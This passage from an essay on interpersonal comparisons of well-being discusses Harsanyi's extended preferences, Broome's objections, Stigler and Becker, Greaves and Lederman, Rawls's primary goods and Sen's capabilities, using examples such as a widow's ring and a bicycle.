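| Extended alternative | Utility for the academic | Utility for the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| An academic's life and characteristics | 3 | 1 |
| An adviser's life and characteristics | 2 | 5 |

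We can't tell who is better off by comparing the scores that people give their own lives. The academic gives his life 3 and the adviser gives hers 5, so she seems better off. But if we double the academic's column, his preferences stay the same and his score rises to 6, so he seems better off. In Broome's notation, this comparison replaces U(x, χ; φ) with a function W(x, χ), in which φ always matches the life we are considering, and W doesn't represent anybody's preferences.

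The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm proposed treating whatever makes two people's preferences differ as part of what they have preferences about, so that it no longer shapes the preferences themselves. Broome calls this a fantasy because he still has an academic's values when he thinks about an adviser's life.

Harsanyi also hints at another argument. If Ann took on all of Ben's characteristics, nothing of Ann would be left, so Ben's life would be exactly as good for her as it is for him. The same would be true for anyone else. So if Ben's life is better for Ben than Carol's is for Carol, being Ben would be better for anyone than being Carol, and everyone should prefer it.

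Broome accepts all of this except the last step, which assumes that people prefer what is better for them. If a life is better for someone *because* she prefers it, then Ann's preference would make Ben better off than Carol, which is hard to believe. If people merely tend to prefer what is better for them, the argument shows at most that rational and well-informed people will agree. Broome doubts even that, because he cares more about adding to knowledge and the adviser cares more about an opulent life, but neither has to be irrational or misinformed. He also doubts that any objective scale ranks every pair of lives.

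Harsanyi could reply that V measures satisfaction rather than preference. He does describe comparing two people as asking how much satisfaction each gets from his own position. The academic and the adviser could then agree about how satisfied each of them is while preferring different lives. But their choices wouldn't reveal how satisfied they are, so an observer would need some other way to measure it.

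### Whether Stigler and Becker make the same mistake

Stigler and Becker also give everyone the same utility function, and explain differences in behaviour by skills and prices. Broome doesn't discuss them, but his example of addiction helps to show how far his objection applies to them. Suppose the more whisky a woman drank yesterday, w₁, the more she wants whisky today, w₂, relative to bread today, b₂. Two functions represent today's preferences equally well:

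U = w₁w₂ + b₂ and U* = w₂ + b₂/w₁

If she has three units of whisky and four of bread today, both functions give 7 when w₁ is 1. When w₁ is 2, the first gives 10 and the second gives 5. So her purchases today can't show whether yesterday's drinking left her better or worse off.

The same goes for music. If a beginner and a practised listener both want appreciation, skill is a means of getting it, as a cheaper ticket would be, and Stigler and Becker haven't mistaken a cause of preference for an object of preference. But if years of listening have changed what the practised listener wants, as Marshall thought, then skill is a cause of his preference, and saying that both listeners want "appreciation" obscures the change in his taste.

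Broome's objection therefore doesn't affect Stigler and Becker's predictions, since a single function that includes the causes can predict everyone's behaviour. But it does stop us from concluding that the practised listener is better off than the beginner, or that the widow gains more from her ring than the dealer would because she produces more remembrance with it. Some choices would provide better evidence, such as a beginner paying for lessons so that he can enjoy music more, which shows a preference about the skill itself. Even then, his choice wouldn't show how his gain compares with anyone else's.

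### When extended preferences differ

Adler raises a different problem for Harsanyi, which is that a person may be unable to take on someone else's characteristics without ceasing to be herself. Greaves and Lederman reply that she can still have preferences about doing so, just as a sick person with no prospect of a cure can prefer to be well. They treat these as preferences about oneself, like Sen's unease at the thought "I take the best chair".

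They agree with Broome, though, that people's extended preferences differ, and argue that this makes it hard to combine those preferences into one ranking. In their example, Olga values an academic's life and Neil values a banker's. Olga may think so little of a banker's ambitions that, if she had them, she would want them to fail. She would then rather be an academic with a banker's tastes than a banker with the same tastes. Neil, who has those tastes, prefers the opposite.

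Greaves and Lederman prove that when people disagree in this way, a ranking can contain a cycle if it follows both each person's preferences about his own life and any preference that everyone shares. We could avoid this by counting extended preferences as rational only if they fit the facts about which lives are better. But if rational people can still disagree about most pairs of lives, we can't rank those pairs. If they can't disagree, the theory is close to circular, since it uses rational preferences to define which lives are better and then uses those facts to define which preferences are rational.

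Greaves and Lederman mention the alternative of comparing people by how high an outcome comes in each person's ranking. The comparison then depends on how finely we list the outcomes. If the list is "nothing", "the copy" and "the widow's ring", getting the ring moves the widow up two places but the dealer only one, because he ranks the ring and the copy equally. If the insurer merges the ring and the copy into one entry, each of them moves up one place. Another option is to treat the strength of a desire as a basic fact that we can compare between people, but Greaves and Lederman note that few people have explored this.

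### Primary goods

The political philosopher John Rawls compared what people have, rather than what they get out of it. His list of "primary goods" includes money and the means to self-respect. London Review of Books' *Freer than others* describes them as multi-purpose goods that any reasonable person would want in most societies. In *Unite sociale et biens premiers* (1982), Rawls argues that how we should compare people depends on how we conceive of a person and society. He thinks of citizens as moral persons who can cooperate for their mutual advantage.

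If the widow and the dealer have the same income, they are equal in that respect, however differently they see a ring. An official can check this from their tax returns, and the list is the same for everyone.

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) objected that primary goods take little account of how much people differ. People's needs vary with their health, climate, work and body size, so the same income can do much more for one person than for another. He argued that this affects a great many people, not just a few hard cases.

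### Capabilities and the bicycle

Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, illustrates his alternative with a bicycle. The bicycle is a commodity, and one of its characteristics, in Lancaster's sense, is that it provides transport. This gives the owner the ability to move about, which Sen calls a capability. The owner may then get pleasure, or utility, from moving about. Sen argues that a person's standard of living consists of capabilities rather than commodities, their characteristics or utility.

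He rejects the first two steps because the bicycle and its characteristics are the same whoever owns it, but it gives no mobility to a disabled owner who can't ride it. He rejects the fourth because someone who can't get around may still be cheerful, and being cheerful doesn't give him a high standard of living.

Suppose two neighbours each have $500 and a job five miles away. One buys a bicycle for $300 and rides to work. The other can't ride and would need a $2,000 scooter, so only the first can get to work, even though they started with the same amount of money. "Able to travel five miles to work" is the same good for both, although different objects provide it for different people. An observer can check whether each neighbour has it by watching them try, without asking how they feel about cycling.

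The goods a person needs for a given capability vary from place to place. Sen cites a suggestion that a child in Western Europe might need a television to follow school lessons, while a child in Tanzania could follow them without one. Adam Smith wrote that custom had made leather shoes a necessity in England, because even the poorest respectable person would be ashamed to appear in public without them. In Sen's view, the capability to avoid shame stays the same while the clothing it requires changes.

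The shoes are harder to check than the bicycle, because an observer has to know how the neighbours see bare feet. But he can ask the neighbours, so he still doesn't have to rely on the person whose standard of living he is judging. The widow's ring is harder still. "Able to keep a memento of one's family" could go on everyone's list, and her ring would provide this while the copy wouldn't. But the observer would need to know her history, and probably ask her, to find out which object counts.

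### Who draws up the list

Somebody has to decide what goes on these lists, and some people won't value what is on them. Kis (2002) argues in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance* that Rawls needs primary goods to be neutral between people's differing preferences but can't guarantee that they are. For example, a monk who has taken a vow of poverty doesn't want more income. Harsanyi thinks it is morally unacceptable to expect other adults to live by our values instead of their own. He also points out that even a very fine person's friendship is worth little to us if we share no interests.

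Capabilities partly avoid this objection, because someone who can cycle can still choose to walk. But providing an ability costs money, and the neighbour who can't ride may prefer a $2,000 piano to a $2,000 scooter. A council that compares people by their mobility will still offer him the scooter.

Lewinsohn-Zamir, in *The Objectivity of Well-Being and the Objectives of Property Law*, replies that an objective list doesn't have to be rigid or elitist, and can allow many kinds of good life. She also argues that theories based on preferences can't avoid objective standards, since their defenders usually exclude preferences that rest on misinformation or prejudice, and someone has to decide which ones those are. Her example of preference without reasons is Herman Melville's clerk Bartleby, who "would prefer not to" work, then refuses food in prison and starves. He gets what he prefers, but it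 is hard to believe his life goes well.

This is a fair reply to Harsanyi, whose informed preferences depend on what the observer thinks the facts are. But he also objects that a list of goods doesn't show which of two people is better off when each has more of a different good. If the widow has better health and the dealer has more money, the list doesn't give us the weights we need to compare them, or the further weights we need to add up everyone's gains as a utilitarian would.

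We may not need a complete ranking. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) models comparisons that rank some pairs of people and leave others unranked. A family without food, shelter or schooling is worse off than a similar family with all three, however we weight the three. But this doesn't help the judge decide between the widow's keepsake and the dealer's $400.
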